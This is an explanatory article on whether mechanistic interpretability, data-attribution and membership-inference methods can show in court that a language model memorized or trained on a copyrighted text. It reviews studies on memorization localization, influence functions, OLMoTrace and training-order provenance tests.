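Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. Unlike the weights, activations exist only while the model processes that prompt. The main components of a layer are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then transforms the activations at each position separately. The MLP's individual units are the model's neurons.

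Activation patching tests which activations a prediction depends on. Take the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, and suppose that a model given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive, were" continues with "proud", as the novel does. The examiner would then:

1. Run the model on some unrelated text and save its activations.
2. Run the Dursley prompt again, but replace the activations at one token and one layer (say "Privet" in layer 4) with the saved ones.
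3. Check whether the model still predicts "proud". If it doesn't, the prediction depended on the information at that spot.
4. Repeat this for every token and layer with many unrelated texts, and then for each later word of the sentence.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used the same sentence as an illustration in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. The book is in the Pile, the public collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained. The researchers patched a small Pythia model on fifty memorized passages and found no spot in the prompt that encoded a whole passage. Some of the recited words depended on nearby grammar and not at all on the prompt's activations, such as a closing bracket that follows an opening one. In the Dursley sentence, a model may need memory to produce "proud" but only a knowledge of ordinary English to produce the "to" that comes next.

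To separate memorization from general knowledge of English, the researchers also trained pairs of models. Both models in a pair started from the same partly trained version of Pythia and continued on the same data, except that one also saw passages published after the Pile's collection ended. The other model, which is nearly identical but did not see those passages, is about as good a control as this field has. It still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first model had memorized.

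For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied activations from the model that had memorized the passages into the control model, which hadn't. This could make the control model produce the next word or two of a passage, but almost never the next four. In most layers, more than half of the successful copies still worked when the control model's own weights did that layer's computation. The two models therefore used much of the same computation, although only one had seen the text.

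Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization is intertwined with general language ability and does not stem from specific weights. Their experiment still supports the view that a model stores text, though a developer might quote their conclusion to argue that it does not. The control model, which differed only in not having trained on the passages, could not recite them. Training on the passages must therefore have left something in the other model's weights, even if it is spread out and useless without the rest of the model, as a compressed file is useless without the program that opens it.

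### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

If an expert alters a few weights and the model stops producing the Dursley sentence, those weights would seem to have held it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

The researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores information instead of removing it. For a prompt ending "Space Needle is in the city of", their model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations, a few layers at a time, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and then tried to overwrite each fact by editing the MLP at various layers.

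Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict how well edits at that layer would work. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The main editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last.

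Editing one part of a model can therefore change its output about Seattle even if tracing did not find the fact there. The study tested short facts, not wording, but an expert who infers from a successful edit that a sentence was stored at the edited location would need a reason to think that sentences behave differently. The edit may have interfered with retrieving the sentence or with a later step.

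### Following the gradients

Activation patching traces information through a single run of the model, whereas gradient-based localization measures properties of the weights, which is closer to what a court wants to know. A gradient measures how sensitive the model's error on a text is to a small change in a given weight. For the Dursley sentence, the examiner would compute the gradient for every weight, score each component by its largest gradient, and compare the pattern of scores with the pattern for sentences the model has not memorized.

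Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues looked for memorized text inside GPT-Neo 125M, an open model with 12 layers and 125 million weights, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024). They took 442 passages from the Pile that the model could continue exactly for fifty tokens, and 12,422 for which it got at most the first ten tokens right. In the lower layers, gradients were larger for the memorized passages than for the others. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out most (both counts start at zero, so this is the third head in the second layer).

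The researchers checked this by adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, aiming to disrupt memorized passages without changing other passages. This worked at least as well as adjusting every weight, while adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. Given Hase's result, this shows that the selected weights are an effective place to intervene, but not that they contain the passages. Stoehr's team also tried activation patching, which pointed to other components.

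The head's behavior is more informative. It draws mostly on rare, distinctive tokens, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe". Changing one such token can disrupt a whole recitation. For one passage, the model recited all fifty tokens of the continuation, but it went wrong after five when the word "email", about twenty tokens before the end of the prompt, was replaced. In the Dursley sentence, a head like this would presumably pick out "Dursley" and "Privet". But it would presumably do the same for new fan fiction set on Privet Drive, so its activity can't show that the model has stored Rowling's sentence.

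The comparison passages were also a poor match for the memorized ones. They came from the training data too, but the researchers chose them because the model continued them badly, so they were probably less predictable as well as less memorized. A later analysis found that 54% of the memorized set was computer code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to predict.

With real training data, nobody knows which weights store a given text, so there is no known answer to check a localization method against. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), Chang, Thomason and Jia therefore wrote a new piece of information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. In a second benchmark, they used each method to pick out the neurons responsible for text that the model had already memorized, then removed those neurons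 to see the effect. They ran the tests on four models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarizes the results as showing that localization can find neurons that contribute to memorization, but that removing them often damages other memorized sequences too.

The planted test has a known answer, so researchers can count a method's mistakes. Forensic scientists should have tested bite-mark analysis the same way. But the researchers confined the new information to a few weights, while ordinary training adjusts all of them. Passing the test shows that a method can find information when it is stored in a few weights, but it doesn't show that models store novels that way.

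### Circuits that start and continue a recitation

Circuit discovery looks at the connections between components, not just the components themselves. For the Dursley sentence it would go like this:

1. Shorten the prompt until the model stops reciting, to find the point where recitation begins. For Llama 3.1 70B, "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" was already enough to set it off.
2. Write a second prompt that is as similar as possible but leads elsewhere, perhaps about a different couple on a different street.
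3. For each connection, estimate how much the prediction would change if the signal from one prompt replaced the signal from the other.
4. Keep the connections with the largest effects, and look for the smallest set that accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two prompts.

Researchers measure the last step with a faithfulness score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the whole model's performance on the first prompt, and $b'$ is its performance on the altered one. A score of 1 means the circuit accounts for the entire difference.

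*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) applied this to GPT-Neo 125M, using 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recited perfectly. The researchers looked for one circuit that starts a recitation and another that keeps it going. The starting circuit needed 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. The continuing circuit needed only 14 to reach 0.98, which made the researchers suspicious.

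The starting circuit also controlled continuation. When the researchers disrupted it partway through a recitation, the share of memorized tokens the model got right fell from 97% to about 13%. The 14-connection circuit was much worse at starting a recitation, with a faithfulness of 0.41. Random sets of connections scored close to zero on the original tasks, so chance does not explain the circuits' performance.

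Disrupting either circuit could also stop recitation in other kinds of text. On computer code, disrupting the starting circuit reduced correct tokens from 77.6% to 9.3%. But the continuing circuit did little to cause recitation on the same code, raising correct tokens only from about 10% to 13%. One would expect this if the circuit is necessary for reciting but doesn't contain the text. Similarly, Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small, easily disrupted trigger starts recitation, while the text itself is stored across the model.

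Judging by their examples, the circuits may have little to do with wording. Many of the examples are formulaic biographies of athletes. In one pair, the prompt describes a South Korean fencer, and the researchers study whether the next token is a full stop or "who". A circuit that handles this choice might play no part in reproducing a novel. The circuits also failed when the researchers set activations to zero or to an average instead of using the paired prompts, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst builds the pairs, and the analyst's other choices can change a circuit too.

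### Reciting or guessing?

Huang and colleagues examined by hand rare passages that a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model appeared to have memorized. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were small variants of text that occurred more often than the count suggested. Another 17% followed a pattern such as a numbered list, and 8% combined common patterns. A version of the model saved before training on the text could already complete some of the passages. A developer who keeps such versions could use them to support a claim that its model composed a passage, and a claimant could ask for them.

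In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tried to find the difference between guessing and recalling a passage inside the model. Attention can be shown as a grid of how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. They trained small image classifiers on these grids to sort passages into three classes: those the model had not memorized, those it could largely guess from the prompt, and those it recalled. They used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights.

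They scored the classifiers with F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% when there are neither. The lowest score for any class was 89.0%. An older four-class scheme scored only 64.7%, mainly because the classifiers could not recognize its category for passages memorized after a few exposures. Sorting into three classes is easier than sorting into four, but the new scheme still scored higher after the researchers adjusted for this.

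The Dursley sentence would probably count as recalled, since nothing before "proud" hints at that word. But an examiner can see that without the classifier. The researchers defined a guessable passage by how much its second half overlaps with its first, which anyone can compute from the text. The classifier's success supports the idea that models process the two kinds of passage differently, which is scientifically interesting but less useful in a dispute over one passage.

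The test set also contained equal numbers of memorized and non-memorized passages, while memorized passages make up perhaps 1% of training data. At that rate, a classifier that found 90% of the memorized passages and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce more than five false alarms for every correct find.

The two most recent studies of which layers matter reached different conclusions. Dentan and colleagues found that guessing depends on the lower layers and recall on the highest ones, and they attribute Stoehr's low-layer head to the code in that dataset. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, first removed code and repetitive passages, and still found that the lower layers were the most involved. They measured how training updates in each layer affected a passage, while Dentan's classifiers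 used only attention patterns in the finished model. Both findings may be right, but an expert who told a court that recitation happens in "the upper layers" could expect to be challenged on it in cross-examination.

Eichin's study has better comparison groups than most. One group contains passages that occurred more than five times in the training data but that the model did not memorize, which lets the researchers separate the effect of memorization from that of repetition. Each group has only 32 passages. The researchers also found that the model no longer exactly reproduced 10–20% of the passages they took from a published list of memorized text, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software, so an examiner should confirm that the model reproduces a passage before looking for the mechanism.

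### Switching parts of the model off

Pruning means removing components and seeing what the model can still do. An examiner might switch off attention heads one at a time and record which ones the model needs to recite the Dursley sentence. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) instead gave each head a switch and let software learn which heads a model could lose without getting worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. They then turned those heads off and counted how many memorized passages the model could still recite.

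Turning off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, reduced the number of passages it could continue exactly for 32 tokens from 5,540 to 473. Its predictions of ordinary text improved slightly. Turning off heads in Pythia 2.8B reduced the number of passages from 20,000 to 2,875, and in Pythia 6.9B from 20,000 to 3,500.

The drop in recitation doesn't show that the memorized passages were in those heads, because turning off the same number of heads at random had a similar effect, leaving 330 passages in GPT-2 XL and 4,326 in Pythia 2.8B. Unlike the targeted removal, random removal also badly damaged the models' general ability. The selection had identified heads the models could do without in ordinary prediction, and losing many heads of any kind stops most recitation. Selecting heads with a different benchmark produced a different set, and removing those also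 reduced recitation. The researchers conclude that memorization is distributed across the attention heads. Their random-removal figures for GPT-2 XL need checking, because the paper gives identical counts for removing 729 heads and 558 heads.

Exact-match counts are also very sensitive to small errors. If pruning made a model get one token in twenty wrong, it would complete only $0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$ of 32-token passages exactly, even though it still had nearly all of the wording. An examiner who prunes a model should therefore report how the probability of each token changed, not just whether the model still recites the passage exactly.

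Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also looked for internal signs that a model is reciting memorized text. On memorized passages, attention heads more often put almost all of their attention on a single earlier token, and the margin between the model's first and second choices was about four times as large as usual. They acknowledge that they did not compare these passages with equally predictable text that the model had not memorized, so these signs may only reflect the model's confidence, which an examiner can already read from the output probabilities.

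A more selective approach uses loss curvature. If shifting a model's weights slightly in some direction steeply raises its error on the Dursley sentence, the loss is sharply curved in that direction. A memorized sentence tends to have a few such directions, but they differ from one sentence to the next. When curvature is averaged over a large body of text, a direction that matters for only one sentence therefore looks almost flat, while a direction that matters for most text stays curved.

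Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used loss curvature to split weight matrices into components and delete the flattest ones. Editing three layers of OLMo 2 7B this way reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which were not used to design the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which learns from examples of the text it should remove, left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit therefore also works on other memorized text, although the quotation test required the model to produce only the last eight tokens.

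The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logic tests and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in a document supplied with the prompt. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, it set out every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The components that Merullo and colleagues deleted evidently contribute to recitation, recall of facts and arithmetic, so we can't tell from their activity whether the model has stored a text verbatim or abstracted knowledge from it.

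The separation is also an average over many passages. In one layer, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, which falls far short of a test for whether the model has memorized a particular sentence. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that curvature in image generators can mark when a model starts to memorize, but does not reflect how many copies of a given image were in the training data.

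The clearest evidence about where models store memorized sequences comes from models that were never trained on language. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small transformers on random strings of 100 zeros and ones. Because the strings are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Halfway through training, the researchers switched to a new set of strings, and the models forgot the old ones. They then restored the old MLP weights in a one-layer model, leaving the newer attention weights in place. This hybrid predicted the old strings better than chance.

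Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention heads carry information about which string the model is reading, while the MLP stores the string's contents. This would explain why disabling attention heads stops recitation even if the wording is stored elsewhere. However, they studied a one-layer model trained on random bits, and the result may not hold for a novel memorized by Llama. Even if it does, MLPs make up a large part of any transformer, so the finding doesn't locate the text precisely.

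### Does anyone have a marker of recitation?

For a court, the value of these methods depends on what the researchers compared memorized text with, and on whether the result held beyond the passages they started from. The newer studies compare as follows:

| Study | Largest model | Comparison text | Test on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | Similar Wikipedia passages that the model had not memorized | Code, emails and web pages; stopping recitation carried over better than causing it |
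| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia 12B | Unmemorized training passages | New passages from the same dataset |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Unmemorized training passages, both rare and repeated | Passages held back from a set of 128 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia 6.9B | Unmemorized training passages, not matched for predictability | They chose the heads without using any memorized text |
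| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Unmemorized text | Historical quotations |

None of these studies compared the memorized text with equally predictable text that the model had never seen, which is the control most needed in a dispute. Huang's paired models come closer, because only one model in each pair was trained on the passages being tested. The largest model in the table has 12 billion weights, about a sixth as many as Llama 3.1 70B, and none of the studies reports a result for a particular novel.

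They also describe how a model processes memorized text, but none extracts the text from the components it identifies. An examiner still has to run the model and look at its output to find out that the word after "were" is "proud".

Two other tools could in principle provide a marker, though the studies in the table used neither. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize. An attribution graph is a diagram that links features to show how the model arrived at a particular word.

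A feature that became active whenever a model recited memorized text would make an impressive exhibit, since a jury could watch it respond to "Privet Drive". Before offering it as evidence, an expert would have to show that it stays inactive on equally predictable text that the model has not memorized, and that it responds to memorized works that were not used to find it. The expert would also need a false-positive rate for the model in dispute. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list validating descriptions of what features respond to among the unsolved problems, and write that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

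### A neuron for an author's style

Suppose an expert finds a neuron in a model that activates on J. K. Rowling's prose but not on other novelists' prose. A claimant might present that neuron as the place where the model stores her books.

The neuron may not be specific to Rowling. Sharkey and colleagues explain that single neurons, like attention heads, typically respond to several unrelated things. If this neuron also responded to railway timetables, an expert who tested it only on novels might never find out.

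Even a neuron that responded only to Rowling's style would not show that the model has stored her sentences. A model needs some way to represent style to continue any text in the same manner, including a parody or a fan's new story that copies no sentence from the books. Llama, for example, imitated the style of *Sandman Slim* without reproducing its sentences. Increasing the neuron's activity might make the output sound more like Rowling, but that would show that the neuron affects style, which copyright does not protect.

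An expert could test a supposed Suzanne Collins neuron by measuring its response to *The Hunger Games* and to *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the newer book that Cooper and colleagues used as a control. If it responds equally to both, it tracks her style or subject matter. If it responds more strongly to the older book, it may be related to memorization, but the expert would still need to rule out other differences between the books and would not have found a sentence from the book inside the model.

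## Tracing an output to training documents

An expert who can't find a sentence inside a model can start from the output instead and look for the training documents behind it. Suppose a chatbot prints a paragraph that also appears in a newspaper article. "The model got it from the article" could mean any of three things:

- Membership: the developer trained the model on the article.
- Influence: the model would have written something else if the developer had left the article out.
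- Match: the output repeats the article's words.

A document may be in the training data, influence an output, or match the output's text, and any of these can be true without the others. A model may repeat an article that was not in its training data because it trained on a copy from another website. If a thousand sites carry the same press release, leaving out one copy would change almost nothing. A model may also take a fact from an article but report it in new words. Researchers have different tools for membership, influence and match, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

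### Training with and without a document

The most direct way to measure influence is to train some models with the document and others without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a document's counterfactual memorization as the difference in how well the two groups predict it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \underset{S \ni x}{\mathbb{E}}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \underset{S \not\ni x}{\mathbb{E}}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

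Here $x$ is the document, $S$ is a random selection of the training data, and $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on that selection. $M$ is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many models. Two invented cases show how the score behaves:

| Text | Accuracy with it in training | Accuracy without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
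| Passage from an obscure memoir | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Page quoting a proverb | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The models predict both texts almost equally well after training on them. But they can predict the memoir only if they trained on that document, whereas they can learn the proverb from many other pages. Extraction tests give the same model a different, matched text as the control, but here the control is the same text given to different models, so it can't be an easier text to predict.

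The proverb's low score means only that this page made little difference, and the models may still have memorized the proverb. Similarly, if a hit song's lyrics are on five hundred websites, removing one page would barely change the model's accuracy, and a developer could present that as proof that the model doesn't depend on the song. An expert for the songwriter should instead ask what happens when every copy and near-copy is removed.

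Zhang and Ippolito's team trained 400 models on each of three collections of text. Each model had about 112 million weights and trained on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the team could use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection. In a collection of news articles, an old announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two nearly identical notices about stock options scored about 0.04 each.

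Nobody could run this experiment on a frontier model, because a single training run costs many millions of dollars. It would also take more than one run with the document and one without, because two runs on identical data produce different models if their starting weights or the order of the data differ. Even with many runs, the experiment would show what the developer's training procedure tends to produce, whereas the dispute in court is about one particular model.

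### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out a document without any retraining. The idea comes from statistics. At the end of training, the weights should be at a point where the documents' pulls on them balance. Removing document $z$ removes its pull, and the weights shift until the rest balance again. The influence function estimates that shift and what it does to the model's error $L$ on an output $q$:

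$$L_{\text{without } z}(q) - L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

There are $n$ training documents. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the error on document $z$ changes with each weight, and $\nabla L(q)$ measures the same for the output $q$. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average training error curves in each direction. Where the error is nearly flat, one document can move the weights a long way, so the inverse of $H$ counts those directions more heavily. A positive result means that the model would be worse at producing $q$ if it had not been trained on $z$.

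Researchers cannot compute this formula exactly for a large model. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, calculate that the gradient for a single document is 16 gigabytes in a model with eight billion weights. The Hessian for that model would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three methods. GradSim leaves out the Hessian, TrackStar replaces it with a table of how the gradients vary together, and K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables.

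The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where any change to the weights would increase the error, but language models rarely reach one. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats its scores as a measure of how the finished model would respond to extra emphasis on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without that sentence would do. An expert who tells a court that "without this article, the model would not have written that" is making the stronger claim, about the effect of retraining.

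### How well influence scores predict retraining

Researchers check influence scores by removing random groups of documents, retraining, and comparing the results with those predicted from the scores. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the results correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

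The best result comes from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. Their method follows the effect of each document through every update in the actual training run, with the starting weights and the order of the data held fixed, instead of approximating the Hessian. It can therefore be used to answer a question about one specific model, which is what a court wants. They tested it on fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a finished model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a much weaker result for another method, even after a wide search for good settings. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to small models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic.

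| Study | Model | Training covered | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma 2B | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* | Pythia 14M | Fine-tuning | 0.11 at best |
| Lee and colleagues | 86 million weights | Whole training run | 0.17–0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million weights | 100 steps at a time | 0.86–0.99 |

The whole-run result suggests that tracing a novel from early in a model's training would be difficult. The quantity that MAGIC carries back through the run grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth gave usable numbers, but their agreement with retraining was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even a window of 400 steps failed, with an LDS of −0.08.

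The rankings of individual blocks of text also didn't carry over to other runs. When Lee's team changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. This matters less if the dispute concerns one model, but an opposing expert who repeated the training with a new seed would get an almost unrelated list. Conclusions about kinds of data were much more stable. When the researchers deleted the worked arithmetic examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random.

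Computing scores for large models is becoming practical, but checking them is still difficult. For a model with 32 billion weights, Heo and colleagues compressed each document's gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes, taking a quarter of a second per document on one chip. At that rate, a thousand chips could process three billion documents in about nine days. But retraining models of this size took too much computation, so the researchers could only check that their compressed scores agreed with those of an older approximation. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more closely with that approximation also predicted the results of retraining better. It is unknown whether this holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

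MAGIC also takes a lot of computation when an expert has many outputs to trace. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to share that computation between outputs, but tests it only on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

### Influential documents that don't contain the output's words

Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the training sentences with the highest influence scores for a fact mentioned only one part of it, as a sentence mentioning Paris but not France would for "Paris is the capital of France." They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported certain facts. For each fact that only the first model had learned, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. Of those sentences, 19% mentioned both parts of the fact and 66% mentioned just one.

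Part of the explanation is that models learn from indirect evidence. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues confirmed this by retraining. For each of 15 grammar rules, they removed every sentence that directly showed the rule, then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen for sharing words with the test questions lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect.

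Repetition matters too. If many documents contain the output's exact words, each of them is dispensable, like any one page that quotes a proverb.

But some of the odd results are errors of the method. In Sindlinger's experiment, 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame an adjustment that stops documents with large gradients from dominating the ranking, because it also inflates the importance of a single name in a very short text. An expert who shows a jury a list of influential documents would have to say which entries reflect real learning and which are artifacts, but there is no good way to tell if the model is too large to retrain.

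These experiments tested grammar and facts, so they don't show that influence functions would fail to find the source of a page the model recites. If a passage appears in only one document, leaving that document out of training should make a large difference, as it did for the rare texts in the 400-model experiment. But neither side can safely treat an influence ranking as a list of what the model copied. The article that ranks first may have contributed only a place name, and another may rank ten-thousandth because the training data contains other copies of the same story.

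### OLMoTrace and other text matching

It is far easier to search the training data for the words of an output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are open. For the largest, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and it takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the response that appear verbatim in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
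2. It keeps the runs made of the rarest words, about one for every twenty tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run. If more than ten contain it, the tool picks ten at random.
4. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the developers sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that starts there, as a dictionary sorts words, so the computer can go straight to the right entry.

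A match proves that the words were in the training data and is strong evidence that the document containing them was too. It doesn't prove that the model learned them from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as causes of the output. In one of their examples, the model writes a story in the style of Tolkien that includes the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool finds the line in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But the line is famous from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and many pages must quote it, so the model could have learned it from any or all of them.

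Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match in two, leaving short fragments that many files share. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. A novelist would have the same problem if the model was trained on a copy of their text with changed names. As with near-copies, then, finding no match doesn't prove that a developer didn't use the text.

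### Membership inference in a courtroom

OLMoTrace needs the training data, which most developers keep secret. Membership inference estimates from the model's behavior alone whether a text was in that data. A simple test measures whether the model gives the text a high probability. Another uses only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a text from the training data will contain fewer very improbable ones. A stronger one, the ratio test, divides the text's probability by the probability a second model gives it, so that predictable prose doesn't count as evidence. Reciting a long passage is better proof of membership than any of these tests, but the tests are meant for texts like *Sandman Slim*, which a model trained on but can't recite.

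In January 2026, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, asked whether such tests could serve as evidence in court. They set up a protocol with three parties. A prosecutor has a text and can query the model, and alleges that the developer trained on the text. The accused developer may have rewritten its training data beforehand in ways that keep the meaning. A judge, who can't see the training data, has to choose a score above which the text counts as a member. (Most copyright cases are civil, so the prosecutor would really be a claimant.)

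The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on texts from five sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, and ran nine membership tests. They then repeated the fine-tuning on paraphrases written by three commercial language models, using software to select the paraphrases that best kept the meaning while changing the words. In a more aggressive variant, they also removed headings, names, numbers and dates.

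They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. A coin toss would give 0.5. These are the ranges across the five sources when fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Average AUC | AUC of the ratio test | Members the ratio test found at a 1% false-positive rate |
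|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| Paraphrased | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Paraphrased, with headings and facts removed | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

Paraphrasing was a less effective defense when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, and the AUC stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8. Models trained on the paraphrases answered questions about the material at least as well as models trained on the originals.

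Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is not sufficient evidence on its own. They are right, but paraphrasing isn't the best reason. If a developer paraphrases texts before training on them, the test misses them, but a missed detection doesn't weaken a positive result in another case. A model trained only on a paraphrase has probably not stored the original wording, so a negative result may be correct if the dispute is about what the weights encode. The developer would still have copied the original to paraphrase it.

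The false-positive rate is a bigger problem because, as with extraction, a cutoff set on one kind of text may not hold for another. Earlier tests often reported high accuracy because the methods detected differences in date or subject between the training texts and the outside texts. Even with the original texts, the average test found only 4–6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. These conditions were favorable because each text appeared three times at the very end of the model's training. According to earlier work that Ertan's team cites, the tests largely fail on the main training data, most of which appears only once.

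### A test based on the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test that has an exact false-positive rate. It is designed for a developer who suspects that a rival's chatbot is a modified copy of the developer's open-weight model, rather than for tracing an output to training documents. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, and the order leaves a faint trace in the model.

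Potts (2026), one of the researchers, explains why in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*. A model's error on a passage drops sharply just after the model trains on it, then gradually rises as later training partly overwrites the effect. In one experiment, OLMo 2 7B's error on an inserted passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then settled between 2.50 and 2.55. The model therefore tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in training than to earlier ones. Potts compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new.

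The test takes a random sample of passages, gets the suspect model's probability for each, and computes the rank correlation between those probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. If the suspect model is independent of that training run, the order is a random shuffle, and any other shuffle would have been just as likely to give a correlation that high. The p-value is therefore valid whatever the passages are about and however easy they are to predict, so the test doesn't need matched controls.

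The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make them detectable. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. The researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had made by modifying Pythia or OLMo models, and got a p-value of about $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six. They also found that the public record for one version of Pythia 2.8B was wrong. It said the model had trained on a copy of the Pile with duplicates removed, but the model's probabilities followed the order of the original Pile, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

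A positive result proves that the suspect model derives from a particular training run. It doesn't prove that a given book was in the data, because the test starts from a list of what was in the data and pools evidence from thousands of passages. It also doesn't show that the weights encode any one passage. A novelist could still use the result as one step in an argument. If a company denies that its chatbot comes from Pythia, and the test shows that it does, then the chatbot's ancestor trained on the Pile, which includes Books3. The Pythia 2.8B discovery suggests that the test could also be used to check a developer's documentation against the model.

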